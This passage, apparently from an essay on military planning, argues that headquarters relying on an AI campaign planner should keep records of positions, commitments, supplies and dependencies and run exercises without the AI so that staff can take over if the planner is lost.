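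Which jobs a force cuts also matters. Richards and Arrington would assign fewer people to running estimates, which are a section's constantly updated assessments of, for example, fuel or the enemy. AI does this work well, but officers learn what the force can do by doing it, and the estimates are the first thing they would need if they had to plan without the AI.

### Taking over on day 20

If the force lost its AI planner on day 20, units could follow the strait plan's existing orders for a few days, but at the first surprise nobody would know how to adapt them. The officers would then have to make a new plan from wherever the force was.

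Staff can take over planning without knowing the reasons for the old plan, just as a chess player can take over a stranger's game without an account of the earlier moves. The chess player can see nearly everything that matters on the board, but a headquarters has a comparable picture of its situation only if someone maintains one.

| What to record | Example on day 20 | What could go wrong without it |
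|---|---|---|
| Positions | Six escorts are at sea and will reach the strait tomorrow | The new plan uses ships that are somewhere else |
| Commitments | A neutral port expects two damaged ships on day 23 | The ships don't come, and the port closes to the force |
| Supplies | The mainland base has tanker fuel for nine days | Air cover ends in the middle of the new plan |
| Dependencies | Two escorts that look idle protect the minesweepers' way out | An officer moves them, and the minesweepers have no cover |

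The last row is the hardest to fill in. The planner may be unable to explain why the campaign should work, but the staff can ask it, for each unit, which other tasks would fail if that unit left. Officers can check many of the answers on a map.

The staff should update this record every few hours and keep copies outside the planner, including at least one on a computer that works without a network. Such copies are becoming less likely to exist by default. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems that the military used to analyse data, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. A force that keeps everything on one platform could lose the planner and the record together.

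Even a complete record takes time to absorb. Bainbridge reported that industrial plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Understanding the state of a campaign would take much longer, so the force should have a few officers who follow the campaign every day.

### Exercises without AI

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to have an "analogue fallback". A headquarters can find out whether it has one only by switching the planner off. An umpire could do this without warning during an exercise, leaving the staff with the planner's record and the latest version of the fallback plan. The exercise should last several days, because on the first day officers can rely on work the AI has already done. The umpire would time how long the staff took to issue orders that units could carry out, and count the errors. Repeating the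 test every year would also supply the missing evidence on whether staffs lose their skill.

Part of the staff can plan without the AI even during a war, when nobody will want to switch off a useful system. If a headquarters has 30 planners, six at a time could spend a week revising the fallback plan by hand, so that each does it one week in five. The other 24 would have more to do. Commanders will be tempted to drop the practice, especially if the AI's plans keep turning out better. But Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because people would so rarely have to take over.

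The exercises would also show the commander how long the staff needs to produce workable orders after losing the planner. If it takes four days, every unit needs standing orders that will keep it safe for that long. The minesweepers in the strait, for instance, should carry instructions for getting out that they can follow without headquarters.
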